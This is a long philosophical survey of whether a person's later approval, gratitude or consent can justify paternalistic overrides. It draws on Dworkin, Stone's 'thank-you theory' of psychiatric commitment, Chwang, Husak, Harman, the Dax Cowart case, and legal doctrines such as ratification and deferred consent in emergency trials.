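# Later approval as a justification for paternalism

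## What "you'll thank me later" claims, and who first defended it

Later approval is any favourable attitude, such as gladness, gratitude, agreement or consent, that a person comes to have towards something others did to them against their wishes. Parents, doctors and lawmakers often appeal to it in advance, as in "you'll thank me later". Since the 1970s philosophers and psychiatrists have disagreed about whether such approval can justify overriding someone's choice. Part of the disagreement is psychological, because people change their minds about past events for many reasons besides having been wrong at the time.

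Compulsory psychiatric treatment is the standard case. A hospital holds a woman for several days under an emergency order, over her objections. Within two days of her admission, a researcher asks whether she believes that she needs to be in a hospital, and she answers "definitely no". The researcher asks again about a month after her discharge, when she is living at home and nobody can compel her to accept treatment, and she says that she did need to be there. But she expresses no gratitude, and she still says that other people made the decision and that she had little control over it and little chance to say what she wanted.

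The woman is a composite. Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed patients this way at two American university hospitals for *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*. About four in ten of the involuntary patients who had denied needing hospitalization later said they had needed it, but patients' reports of coercion did not change.

Her doctors might take her second answer as vindication. Whether they would be right to do so depends on what they did to her and what they think her answer proves.

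### Paternalism, soft and hard

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) defined paternalism roughly as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's own good. His later entry *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out three conditions. An act or omission is paternalistic towards someone if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, if they have not consented to it, and if the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve their welfare or otherwise serve their interests, values or good. The person need not have objected. A doctor who quietly withholds a diagnosis acts paternalistically even though the patient has neither agreed nor objected. An override is a single paternalistic act in which someone does, withholds or blocks something against what the person has chosen.

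The condition about reasons excludes much of what happens in psychiatric wards. Dworkin counts civil commitment (confinement in a hospital by legal order, without a criminal charge) as paternalism only when its purpose is to keep the patient from harming himself. If the woman's doctors had held her because she threatened a neighbour, the neighbour's safety would be their justification and her thanks would hardly matter. So suppose they held her for her own sake.

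Soft paternalists allow interference only where the person may not be choosing voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. In Mill's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and he speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and must let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop him even then. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, describes hard paternalism as restricting conduct that is substantially autonomous and mainly concerns the person himself.

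Defenders of commitment usually present it as soft paternalism, arguing that the illness has impaired the refusal. On that view, the doctors don't strictly need the woman's later approval. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* makes the same point with the bridge example, using "weak paternalism" to mean interference with impaired decisions. People whose judgment was impaired will probably come to accept and appreciate what others did for them, but if the man at the bridge goes on condemning his rescuers, that doesn't make the rescue wrong. Later approval matters more when nobody can tell at the time whether the refusal was impaired. It matters most when the person made an informed, unimpaired choice, because the intervener then needs some answer to "it was my choice".

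### Dworkin's wager

In his essay, Dworkin mostly argues against John Stuart Mill, who held in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him. Dworkin found two arguments in Mill. The more prominent one is that people know their own interests better than officials do, so compulsion tends to have bad results. Dworkin thought this could support only a presumption against paternalism, since stopping a man from selling himself into slavery, for example, may well be the lesser evil. Mill's other argument is that coercing an adult for his own good denies his standing as an independent agent, and that being able to choose is good whatever one chooses. Evidence that the coercion did him good doesn't answer that argument, but consent might, and Dworkin called consent the only acceptable way of marking out an area of justified paternalism.

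Dworkin started with children, toward whom nearly everyone accepts some paternalism. Children lack some of the capacities that rational decisions require (they find it very hard to put off a pleasure, for instance), and they face real dangers that can do permanent harm. He argued that these facts make it permissible, and even a duty, for a parent to restrict a child. But he added a moral limit on the parent's power, that the child should eventually come to see that the parent was right. He described parental paternalism as a "wager by the parent" that the child will one day recognise the restrictions as wise. He called this idea future-oriented consent, meaning consent based on what the child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now.

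In Dworkin's argument, the child's incapacity and the danger are the reason to interfere, and the expected approval only limits the interference. He never suggested that a parent may do anything to a child as long as the child will later approve. He also did not say what follows for a parent whose child never approves as expected.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, credits Dworkin as the first to suggest that consent might have force after the fact, though he adds that the suggestion was condensed and that Dworkin never followed it up. (John Rawls had asked for something close to it a year earlier, in *A Theory of Justice*, where he required that the person be likely to accept the decision once his rational powers had developed or recovered.)

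Dworkin was far more cautious about adults. He rejected the argument that, because adults also suffer from ignorance and weak will, we only do what they would do if fully rational when we restrain them, and so aren't really interfering with them. He thought nothing was gained by disguising an interference as something else. For adults, he appealed to other kinds of consent. Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he says when the Sirens sing, and the crew may hold him to the order because he gave it. Where nobody has given such an order, Dworkin asked what protections fully rational people, knowing their own failings, would agree to as a sort of "social insurance policy" against far-reaching and irreversible mistakes.

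An adult's later judgment appears once in the essay, in a passage about seat belts. A driver knows the accident statistics and still insists that the nuisance of fastening the belt outweighs the risk. Dworkin was inclined to call this weighing irrational, by which he partly meant to predict that after a serious accident the driver would admit the inconvenience hadn't been so bad. He observed that this prediction concerns how the driver will evaluate the consequences as well as what they will be, and that people are more reluctant to accept interference where values are in dispute. He did not mention that the driver who changes his mind is one who was not made to wear a belt. A driver whom the law had compelled to wear one might never have the accident, and might resent the belt for the rest of his life.

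### Stone's thank-you theory

Three years after Dworkin's essay, Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law and psychiatry at Harvard, made a similar appeal on behalf of adult patients. He opposed the direction American courts were taking. In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a federal court held that Wisconsin could confine a mentally ill person only with proof, based on a recent overt act, attempt or threat, of an extreme likelihood of immediate harm to himself or others. Many states had required only illness and a need for treatment. The court also required most of the safeguards of a criminal trial, including counsel and proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

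Stone's monograph *Mental Health and Law* (1975) proposed a different test, called the "Thank You Theory" of civil commitment. In his review of the book, Roger Peele (1976) described the test as whether the former patient, having recovered their rationality, would say "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against my will." Robitscher (1978), also reviewing the book, quoted Stone's own, rather different wording, in which the test is whether a reasonable man, as ill and as wretched as the patient, would trade some of his liberty in that institution for a treatment with a known range of results in similar cases.

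Stone attached conditions to the theory. The illness must be serious and the diagnosis reliable. The patient's refusal must be incompetent, meaning that the patient is in no state to weigh the offer. There must also be a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution, a condition Stone hoped peer review would enforce. This last condition makes the justification depend on the hospital as well as the patient, so the same patient could be properly committed to a ward that treats people but not to one that only confines them.

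Peele's question is easy to confuse with Stone's. A commitment passes Stone's test if a reasonable man would have accepted the bargain, even if the actual patient leaves in a fury and never forgives anyone. For Stone, the illness, the incompetent refusal and the prospect of benefit justify the commitment, and the hospital deserves thanks whether or not the patient gives them.

Stone objected to making dangerousness the test for commitment, because he doubted that psychiatrists could predict danger to others and thought the test picked out the wrong people. Peele reports him arguing that if courts confine only those they find dangerous beyond a reasonable doubt, the system will tend to release the patients it can treat and hold the ones it can't. He called the demand for near-certainty "abolition disguised as reform". In *Developments in Law and Psychiatry*, Stone (1981) complained that the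 courts' model neglected psychotic patients, the vast majority of whom are not dangerous, and left hospitals holding people they were not yet allowed to treat. He also blamed it for an increase in violence by patients, though his account is partisan.

He wanted to return dangerous behaviour to the criminal law, so that the prospect of benefiting the patient would be the sole ground for civil commitment. This position is simpler than the one it replaced but more open to objection. Without the aim of protecting others, commitment is purely paternalistic, and its justification depends on whether it really is good for the person who doesn't want it.

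### Validating and evidential claims

"You'll thank me later" can express two different claims. One, the validating claim, is that later approval makes overriding someone's choice permissible. Chwang defends a version of this claim. Consent given beforehand can make an otherwise forbidden act permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery, and he argues that consent given afterwards can do the same, for example in research on emergency patients who could not be asked in time.

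The more modest, evidential claim is that later approval is evidence that the override was justified on other grounds. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, takes this view of coercive treatment. He says that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, that may show that it was reasonable to impose the treatment. Their approval doesn't cancel their earlier refusals, but it suggests that the doctors may have been right not to give those refusals too much weight.

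In the opening case, the woman now says that she needed hospital. Her statement is some evidence that the doctors judged her condition correctly, because she knows some of the relevant facts, such as how she was living in the week before she was admitted. But she has not waived anything. She still regards the admission as something that other people forced on her, and if she wanted an apology, or wanted to sue over how the staff treated her, agreeing that she was ill would not take away her complaint.

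The reverse is also possible. Suppose the hospital confused her file with another patient's, and she was perfectly well. She spends the days resting, thinks over a marriage that has been making her miserable, and tells the researcher a month later that she doesn't mind what happened and has no wish to complain. If the validating claim is true, her attitude may be enough to make the confinement permissible. But it is not evidence that the doctors decided well, because they had no grounds for confining her.

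On the validating claim, other patients' thanks cannot justify treating a patient against her will, because only she can waive her own complaint. Their thanks can still be evidence, though. If most patients with a certain illness later say that they needed treatment, a doctor has learned something relevant to the next patient who refuses. Despite its name, Stone's theory fits this evidential use better, because it appeals to a reasonable man and to results "in similar cases". Dworkin's wager is harder to classify, because he never said whether the child's later approval makes the parent right or only shows that the parent was right.

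### Why the idea attracts

The appeal to later approval rests on the person's own future view of their good, whereas most defences of paternalism ask the person to defer to somebody else's. It therefore seems to answer Mill on his own terms. Mill even left room for it. In a passage on irrevocable commitments that Dworkin quotes, he allowed that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgment holds only where that judgment rests on actual, and especially present, experience. A woman who refuses a treatment she has never had is guessing about it, but a month after receiving it she can judge from experience.

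Later approval is also attractive in theory because it offers the hope of never having to choose between a person's autonomy and her good. If she endorses the override, she has put her own authority behind what was good for her. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, as Pope summarises him, listed four ways the two might be related. They might always coincide, or they might usually coincide but sometimes conflict, in which case the good takes priority, autonomy does, or one has to balance them case by case.

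The hope that a patient will later approve is easier to hold after treatment than before it. Beforehand, "you'll thank me later" is a prediction made by the doctor whose conduct is in question, and the argument includes the patient's judgment only as the doctor imagines it.

Even when the approval comes, one may doubt that it justifies the intervention. The woman refused on the night she came in, and it isn't obvious how anything she says a month later could change what her refusal required of the people who heard it. One may also doubt that her approval can be trusted. Since refusing, she has been treated and discharged, and she may have wanted to make peace with what can't be undone. Any of these could have changed her answer without teaching her anything about whether she had needed to be there.

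## Being glad, being grateful, endorsing and consenting after the fact

A month after her discharge, the woman in the opening case said that she had needed to be in hospital. She might instead have said that she was glad her doctors had kept her there, that she was grateful to them, that they had decided rightly, or that she didn't hold the decision against them. "Thank you" can express any of these attitudes. But people often have one without the others, and some are irrelevant to whether the doctors acted permissibly.

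### What a thank-you can express

In *Transforming Others*, the philosopher Dana Howard (2015) describes being glad as preferring that things turned out as they did, whatever emotion goes with it. A person can be glad in this sense without approving of whoever caused the outcome. In an example from Chwang, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad that the bag went into the river and still be right to ask the prankster to pay for the ruined contents.

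The woman told the researcher only that she had needed the intervention, which is a belief about her condition at the time. She could believe this and still wish that her doctors had given her sister another hour to persuade her to go voluntarily. She could also believe it without being glad, if she lost a job she loved because of the stay and now thinks she would have been better off ill at home.

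Gratitude is a response to a person's good will. Telech (2026), in *Gratitude's Fitting Growth*, observes that a natural event or a malicious person may bring about something one wanted, and that one may then be glad without being disposed to thank anybody. The owner of the bag has nothing to thank the prankster for. A patient, on the other hand, might thank the psychiatrist who sat up with her half the night and still think that the psychiatrist was wrong to sign the order. (The woman in the opening case did the reverse, granting the need without offering any thanks.)

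Gratitude doesn't even show that the benefactor did more than duty required. Many philosophers have thought that people don't owe thanks for what they were owed, but Segal (2025), in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed*, argues that they sometimes do. Suppose a trained rescuer in a boat sees a swimmer struggling in a riptide and can reach him without serious risk. He owes her thanks for the rescue even though she had a duty to carry it out. So a former patient's gratitude is compatible with her doctors having had a duty to treat her. It is also compatible with their having wronged her, because people sometimes wrong others out of kindness.

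Endorsement is the judgment that the decision to intervene was justified. Howard separates it from mere acceptance with the example of a parent who gambles his child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy with the money and still think that his father should not have risked it. Endorsement can also occur without gladness. A patient whose operation went badly may wish it had never happened, yet agree that operating was sensible given the evidence the surgeon had.

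Consent given afterwards is harder to describe, and some philosophers doubt that there is any such thing. Chwang thinks there is, and identifies the attitude involved as "not minding". A person who doesn't mind what someone did has considered it and decided not to seek compensation or press charges, even if she doesn't like it. For example, a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper in his dissertation and asked permission only later. Chwang had no desire for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind and told him so. The owner of the bag, by contrast, welcomes what happened but has waived nothing.

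Chwang points out that consent given beforehand often works this way too. Someone who agrees to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant may well prefer her own, and may agree only because she would rather concede than argue, lose and eat alone. Chwang therefore thinks that both defenders and critics of later consent are mistaken when they explain consent with words like "welcoming", "approval" and "gratitude", which all imply wanting the thing.

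### Dax Cowart

In a much-discussed medical case, a patient held some of these attitudes without the others. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and burned Cowart, who was in his mid-twenties, over roughly two thirds of his body. He lost his sight and most of the use of his hands. For more than a year he asked his doctors to stop treating him, both because the baths and dressings were agonising and because he didn't want the life he expected to have. A psychiatrist who examined him thought him competent to decide, but the doctors continued treatment with his mother's consent. Cowart survived, became a lawyer, married, and spent much of his later life arguing that patients must be free to refuse treatment.

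He reportedly came to value that life a good deal, but he never stopped holding that it was wrong to treat him against his will. His case is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks a good outcome is enough to justify the treatment. His doctors may have been right that a blind and badly scarred man could live happily, but he refused only partly because he predicted otherwise. He also refused because of the pain and because he thought the decision was his.

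It isn't clear that Cowart was even glad, in Howard's sense. To be glad of the treatment, he would have to prefer everything that happened, including the months of forced treatment, to the death he had asked for. A person can enjoy his life and still think it wasn't worth what he went through to get it. By most accounts, Cowart said that he would refuse again in the same circumstances, even knowing how well things could turn out.

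Those who think later approval can make overriding a refusal permissible can't just dismiss Cowart as ungrateful. If Cowart's later approval would have made his burn treatment permissible, it seems his later condemnation should count against it just as heavily. And someone else with the same burns, who also refused and was given the same treatment, might have thanked the doctors.

### Whether approval comes too late

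In "Paternalism: Does Gratitude Make It Okay?" (1994), Tziporah Kasachkoff argues that gratitude does not justify paternalism. The view that it does has had few serious defenders. Chwang complains that critics such as Kasachkoff attribute the idea to Dworkin, who never used the word "gratitude", and so attack the weakest version of the view. He makes the same complaint about a case of Donald VanDeVeer's, in which a gang of hoodlums knocks a man out and he misses a plane that later explodes, killing everyone on board. The man may be delighted to have missed the plane, but nobody, Chwang included, thinks this makes the beating permissible.

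The main argument against the validating claim (that later approval makes the override permissible) starts from how prior consent works. A surgeon owes it to a patient not to cut him open. If he consents, she no longer owes him that, so she doesn't wrong him by operating. Consent works by changing what she owes him when she acts. What he says later can't change what she owed him when she operated, so it can't make the operation permissible.

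In *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Donald Van De Veer (1979) put the point in terms of rights. It is reasonable to think that a person has a right until he gives it up, and Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how somebody could give one up retroactively.

Angela Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, tests the argument against two cases in which the person is glad afterwards. In the first, a man with a broken nose agrees to surgery to restore its function but clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting which patients will like their results, does the cosmetic work anyway. The man loves his new nose and says he would have agreed if he had known how it would look. The second case really happened. A woman on a canyon-swinging trip stood at the edge of a cliff and told her boyfriend not to push her, but he did, and afterwards she said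 she was glad. She had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, but Sun thinks she had revoked that instruction. Sun holds that the surgeon and the boyfriend both committed serious wrongs, and that the decision not to press charges doesn't change this.

Sun then changes the nose case to fit Chwang's account more exactly. In the new version, the patient wakes up angry, but after some years the anger fades and he no longer minds. Chwang's view implies that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which Sun finds implausible. This is a better test than the original because Chwang's theory concerns not minding, and a man who is delighted with his nose might still mind what the surgeon did.

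In *Paternalism and Rights*, Daniel Groll (2018) holds that competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely for the sake of their own good, unless they authorize somebody else to. His example is Fatima, who is losing her hearing at loud concerts and whose friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her at home. Groll doesn't conclude that surprise parties and presents are wrong, because people can usually presume that these are authorized. Rob can't presume that about what he did. Fatima may thank him at sixty for her good hearing, but on Groll's view he would still have hidden her keys without her authority.

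A second difficulty is that approval comes after the decision it is meant to justify. Suppose a man and a woman with the same illness refuse admission at the same hospital on the same night and give the same reasons. One doctor, who knows the same things about each, holds and treats them in the same way. A month later the woman tells the doctor that she doesn't mind, and the man says that he will never forgive the doctor. If later approval is what makes an override permissible, then the doctor acted permissibly towards the woman and wronged the man, although he treated them identically and couldn't have known which of them would approve.

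Douglas Husak makes much the same complaint in *Paternalism and Consent* (2010), using the example of Billy, a four-year-old who would rather skip his vegetables and eat only ice cream. His father withholds the ice cream until the vegetables are gone. Husak reads Dworkin's wager strictly, as the view that the father is justified if Billy comes to appreciate the rule and unjustified if he doesn't. On that reading, the father can't know at dinner whether he may withhold the ice cream. It is also not obvious which of Billy's later opinions would decide the matter, since he may resent the rule at ten, welcome it at thirty and resent it again at fifty. And if a bus kills Billy at five, he will never form a later opinion, but nobody would conclude that his father was wrong to withhold the ice cream.

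Husak thinks the father was justified by what was true at dinner. The restriction was minor, health is plainly worth having, the method was likely to work, Billy was too young to judge, and a father is the right person to make such a rule. Husak tentatively holds that a lack of consent, at any time, makes no difference to whether paternalism is justified.

Husak also doubts that what Dworkin described is consent at all. Suppose his wife leaves him for another man, and the division of their property depends on whether he consented to the separation. Later he marries someone he loves more and decides that his first wife did him a favour. She couldn't then go to court and claim that he had consented to her leaving.

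Some judgments properly depend on later events. The philosopher Eva Kittay argues that good care needs "completion", meaning that the person cared for endorses its benefits, explicitly or implicitly. Daniel Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, objects that her attempt to distinguish care from paternalism in this way faces many problems. Still, it makes sense to say that care succeeds only once the patient takes it up, just as a lesson succeeds only once the pupil learns something. Permission is different, because people need to know whether they have it before they act.

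### Chwang's reply

Chwang argues that each of these objections, if it worked, would also defeat consent given beforehand, and that since everybody accepts prior consent, everybody should drop the objections.

He replies to the charge that later consent is mysterious by arguing that consent is the same attitude before and after the act. Whether the operation is still to come or already over, the patient considers the surgeon's action, does not mind it, and so gives up any demand for compensation. He sees nothing strange in having that attitude towards the past.

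Later consent may be the same attitude as prior consent, but it doesn't seem to have the same effect. Segal lists being owed an apology or repair among the marks of having been wronged, and says that having been wronged explains the debt. If that is right, a patient who gives up a claim to compensation has that claim only because somebody wronged her. Similarly, a creditor who forgives a loan doesn't make it true that nobody borrowed the money. Prior consent prevents the claim from arising, whereas later consent cancels one that already exists. Chwang can answer that this makes little practical difference if the patient no longer minds and nobody else has standing to complain on her behalf. That may be so between the patient and her doctor, but the difference matters to the hospital, which has to decide whether he should do it again.

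Chwang's reply to the timing problem is that we can judge an act either by the facts, whether or not the agent could have known them, or by what the agent could reasonably expect. Suppose a patient refuses surgery, but someone tampers with the evidence so thoroughly that the surgeon has every reason to believe he agreed. She acted wrongly, through bad luck, if we judge her by the facts, but not if we judge her by what she could reasonably expect. Chwang says the same of a doctor who reasonably expects a patient's later consent but never gets it because lightning kills the patient first. Critics who blame the doctor and excuse the surgeon are judging the doctor by the facts and the surgeon by her expectations.

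Chwang is right that the objection can't rest on luck alone. But the claim that later consent validates an override faces problems on either way of judging. If we judge by expectations, the justified expectation of consent authorizes the doctor, and Chwang says that on this way of speaking the consent itself "conveys no power at all". This treats the two patients from the same night alike and removes the timing problem, but it also means that what they say a month later plays no role. The remaining claim is that a sound prediction of approval can justify an override, which Howard also rejects.

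If we judge by the facts, the later consent does count, but the timing problem returns, and the comparison with the deceived surgeon doesn't remove it. When she picks up the scalpel, her patient has already refused, and somebody could tell her so. On the night of the admissions, neither patient has yet decided whether to forgive the doctor. Chwang offers the example of a bank loan, where a person's power to borrow today depends on repaying later. But a borrower who defaults still had the power to borrow. The bank lent because it expected repayment, as Chwang allows in a note, and the default doesn't turn the loan into a theft.

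A utilitarian who thinks an act is right if it actually has the best results has to accept that later events affect whether it was right, and a patient's peace of mind could be among those results. But the patient's approval would then matter only as one good consequence to be weighed against others. It would not have consent's special power to make something permissible because the person concerned agreed to it.

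Kasachkoff asked what happens if a person is grateful at first but comes to regret the intervention after a further change of values, and whether there is any limit on how often such changes can revise the verdict. Chwang replies that people also waver before an intervention, and that we can't simply go by their last opinion before it happens, since a man may refuse sober on Monday and agree drunk on Tuesday. He reports Feinberg's proposal that the most voluntary decision should count, with ties perhaps going to the earlier one, and admits that there are hard cases for that rule too. This reply seems fair, but wavering before an intervention stops mattering once it happens, whereas wavering about it afterwards can continue for the rest of the person's life.

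The hardest objection is the case of a man who has sex with women despite their refusal because he knows that they always come round later. Chwang replies that the case misleads by suggesting that the women welcome it afterwards, which isn't the same as consenting. He adds that even if the man plainly acts wrongly, sex is a special case. If a woman agreed yesterday but refuses now, her refusal protects her too, and nobody takes that to discredit prior consent in general. When something so intimate is at stake, a refusal at the time usually outweighs consent given before or after.

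That concession may weaken his argument more than he allows. If refusals carry special weight when others want to use a person's body, they should also carry it when doctors want to inject her or operate on her. Sun restricts her own argument to consent about the body for a similar reason. Chwang's persuasive cases involve no refusal. The graduate student hadn't asked, the man on Mill's unsafe bridge had no time to answer, and an unconscious patient can't be asked. An override goes against what the person has chosen. Even if later consent can stand in for a missing answer, the claim that it can cancel a refusal needs further argument.

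### Approval after the fact in law

Lawyers have had to decide what later approval can do, and they have given different answers for different purposes.

Criminal law gives no effect to consent given after the fact. A victim may ask the prosecutor to drop the case, but that doesn't make the assault lawful. *It's Good to Be Autonomous*, a paper on consent in criminal law, contrasts this total rejection with the limited recognition that the law gives to consent given well in advance. The paper discusses Peter Westen's argument that neither Mill's account of consent nor Feinberg's fully explains this pattern. If consent matters because it serves people's interests, as on Mill's account, the total rejection is puzzling, since people often judge an event better once they have been through it. Feinberg's account can explain the rejection. If consent matters because each person is sovereign over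 his own life, others need his permission when they act, and forgiving them later doesn't mean they had it.

Later approval has the most force in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. If an employee with no authority to buy anything orders steel in his company's name and the company then adopts the order, courts treat it as authorized from the start. This adoption, which lawyers call ratification, binds the company to pay, generally binds the seller to deliver, and ordinarily prevents the company from holding the employee liable for exceeding his authority.

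The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets strict conditions for ratification. The employee must have acted, or claimed to act, on the company's behalf. The company must have legal capacity and know the material facts. It must accept the whole transaction or none of it, so it can't keep the steel and refuse to pay for it. Ratification doesn't help someone who obtained it by misrepresentation or duress, and it doesn't protect the employee from the company's claims if the company adopted the deal only to avoid a loss.

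Several of these conditions would be sensible tests for a former patient's thanks. The woman from the opening case may not know whether the doctors considered treating her at home. If she fears that they will readmit her unless she sounds appreciative, her thanks count for little in their favor. And if she has made the best of something she can't undo, she is like the company that adopts a bad contract to limit the damage. The rule about taking the whole transaction fits her case less well. It protects sellers from buyers who want the benefits without the burdens. Her case has no seller, so she can approve of some of what happened and not the rest.

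Even a perfect ratification wouldn't show that the employee had authority when he ordered the steel. The court treats him "as though" he had it because this conveniently settles who must pay whom. Ratification also concerns dealings with outsiders, where the company's approval gives effect to a contract made in its name. When doctors hold a patient against her will, there is no outsider and no contract to adopt. By ratifying, she could usefully do no more than release the doctors from her own complaint.

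Chwang's main practical example is emergency research. A trial of treatments for cardiac arrest has to enrol people who are unconscious, so researchers in some countries enrol them first and ask them or their families for consent as soon as possible. This is usually called deferred consent. The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation (2014) permits it if, among other things, the emergency leaves no time to ask beforehand, the trial poses only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment, and the investigator knows of no earlier objection by the patient. A patient who consents afterwards agrees to stay in the trial, while one who declines can leave and object to the use of data already collected.

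The consent therefore governs what the researchers do from then on, including with the data. It doesn't make the enrolment lawful, because the other conditions already did. Many cardiac-arrest patients die before anybody can ask them, and their enrolment is still lawful. American rules are clearer on this point. Since 1996 the Food and Drug Administration has allowed some emergency trials to go ahead without consent. Researchers must tell the patient or the family at the earliest opportunity that they may withdraw, but they don't need consent to what they have already done. Under the European rule about earlier objections, nobody can use deferred consent to get round a known refusal.

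The oldest of these doctrines is *negotiorum gestio*, the Roman law on managing somebody else's affairs without being asked. Suppose a storm damages a man's house while he is away, and a neighbour props it up at his own expense. Roman jurists let the neighbour recover what he had spent if he had acted usefully, whether or not the owner thanked him. Ulpian, writing in the early third century, said that the neighbour could recover it even if the house later burned down.

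Modern civil codes keep the idea. Under the German Civil Code, the neighbour can claim his expenses if the work served the owner's interest and matched the owner's actual or presumed wishes. If the work went against those wishes and he should have realized it, he must pay for any damage that follows, even if he was careful, unless he was carrying out certain duties in the public interest. If the owner later approves, the neighbour can claim his expenses even if the work did not meet those conditions. Under the French code, the owner's ratification has the same effect as commissioning the work. So approval matters most to a neighbour who misjudged, since one who judged well already has a claim based on what he could tell about the owner's wishes on the day of the storm.

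## Predicting that someone will be glad

On the night of an admission, the doctor can only predict that the patient will later approve. Chwang's defence of later consent ended up relying on prediction too, since he allowed that a reasonable expectation of consent could by itself authorize a doctor to act. The forward-looking argument is "you will be glad I did it, so I may do it". People reason about their own choices in much the same way every day, and it mostly works well.

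### The paper and the child

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) begins with an evening when she could work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realises that if she works, she will be glad the next day that she did, and concludes that she should work. Nothing seems wrong with this reasoning.

She then describes two parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. They can choose a cochlear implant (a device that stimulates the hearing nerve), which in her version would let him follow speech and learn to talk. But they have deaf friends whose deafness has shaped their characters and friendships, and neither these friends nor their parents wish that surgery had changed them. Stevie's parents therefore predict that if they refuse the implant, they will love the man he becomes and be glad they refused, and they conclude that they should refuse. A fourteen-year-old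 girl who is thinking of having a baby can reason the same way, since she will love the child dearly and won't wish that she had waited. Yet nearly everyone thinks she should wait, and Harman also thinks that Stevie's parents should choose the implant.

Sometimes the mistake in such reasoning is obvious. A drug might warp someone's judgment so that she would be pleased with the ruinous decisions she made under its influence, but nobody would take it for that reason. The young mother's judgment isn't warped. She may see clearly that she would have been a better parent at twenty-five, and that her life would have gone better, and still not wish her son out of existence. Harman thinks this attitude is entirely reasonable, so the flaw in the girl's reasoning can't be that the attitude she predicts is foolish.

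Another suggestion is that the girl's reasoning fails because she would be glad whatever she did. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will love that child and be glad she waited. By the same reasoning, she should both conceive now and wait, so the reasoning must contain a mistake. Harman accepts that the girl would be glad either way but denies that this explains the mistake. People who expect to be glad either way tend to conclude that they can't choose wrongly. If they were right, having a baby at fourteen would be a reasonable choice. Harman thinks it is unreasonable, and that an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this.

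Harman's own explanation starts from a principle that might support such reasoning, which she calls Reflection for Desires. Suppose a person reasonably believes that she will one day reasonably prefer that something be so, and that by then she will be at least as well placed as she is now to know the facts and judge what is valuable. According to the principle, she should prefer it already. Harman models this on a principle about belief that some philosophers accept. Under that principle, if a juror knew that next week she would reasonably think the defendant guilty, with at least as much evidence and as good judgment as she has now, she should think him guilty now, because her future self is in effect an expert she can consult early.

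Harman argues that even if beliefs work like this, desires don't. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and whether the defendant did it won't change in a week. But what it is reasonable to prefer does change, because the people we love change. Between refusing the implant and Stevie's twentieth birthday, his parents needn't learn anything relevant to their decision. They come to love a particular deaf young man, which gives them a reason for gladness that they couldn't have had when he was a baby, before deafness had shaped him. A preference can therefore be reasonable afterwards but unreasonable beforehand, so the principle is false.

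Harman holds that deafness limits a life in ways that its own goods, such as belonging to deaf culture, don't outweigh, though many deaf people would deny that. But her case against the principle requires only the weaker claim that Stevie's parents aren't obliged to prefer refusing, and the fourteen-year-old's case involves no judgment about deafness. She credits Philip Pettit with a different objection, that she has shown the principle to fail only where love is involved. She answers that once the general principle has failed, nobody has any reason to believe a restricted version. That seems hasty, because her own account of why love makes a difference suggests that the principle might hold where nothing like love is involved, and she later came close to saying so.

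### When gladness is a sign

Harman still thinks that she was right about the paper. Finishing it matters more than seeing the film, which explains both why she should work and why she would be glad she had. Her gladness is a reliable sign that working was the right choice, though it isn't what makes it right. She thinks that predicting one will be glad of an act is typically a good reason to believe one should do it, but that other facts can cancel this reason.

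Harman calls facts that cancel the reason provided by predicted gladness "defeaters", and gives a partial list of four. The reason lapses if the gladness would be unreasonable, if it would rest on misleading evidence, if it would arise from love for or attachment to someone, or if it would arise from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Someone who overlooks an obvious defeater reasons badly. Harman regards someone who had no way of knowing about the defeater as unlucky, like anyone who draws a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence.

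A few years later, in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) applied this to the reports of people who have already lived through something. A woman deciding whether to have children may ask parents whether it was worth it. Harman warns that a parent may slide from "I'm glad I had my son" to "my life is better than it would have been without children", which doesn't follow. She doesn't reject parents' testimony, but recommends asking them why they think so. Their answer is little evidence about whether children made their lives better if their main reason is that their child wouldn't otherwise exist, but it may be good evidence if they have weighed the benefits and drawbacks of having children.

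Asking former patients why they are glad would also help show whether their doctors were right to keep them in hospital. Suppose two women are glad they were kept there. One explains that she had stopped eating and had no idea how ill she was. The other explains that she met her husband on the ward. Both have good reason to be glad, but the second woman's reason has no bearing on whether the doctors were right. A survey that recorded only that the women were glad would count their answers the same way.

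### From "I'll be glad" to "you'll be glad"

Harman's reasoners are mostly deciding how to shape their own lives, and even Stevie's parents, as she first presents them, predict their own gladness rather than his. Howard thinks parents usually care more about what the child will think, and she recasts the argument as "you'll be glad I did it." She also narrows its conclusion from the claim that the act is the right thing to do to the claim that it is a permissible way to treat the other person. A surprise party may be a good way to treat John and still be a mistake if his husband had planned to cook him dinner.

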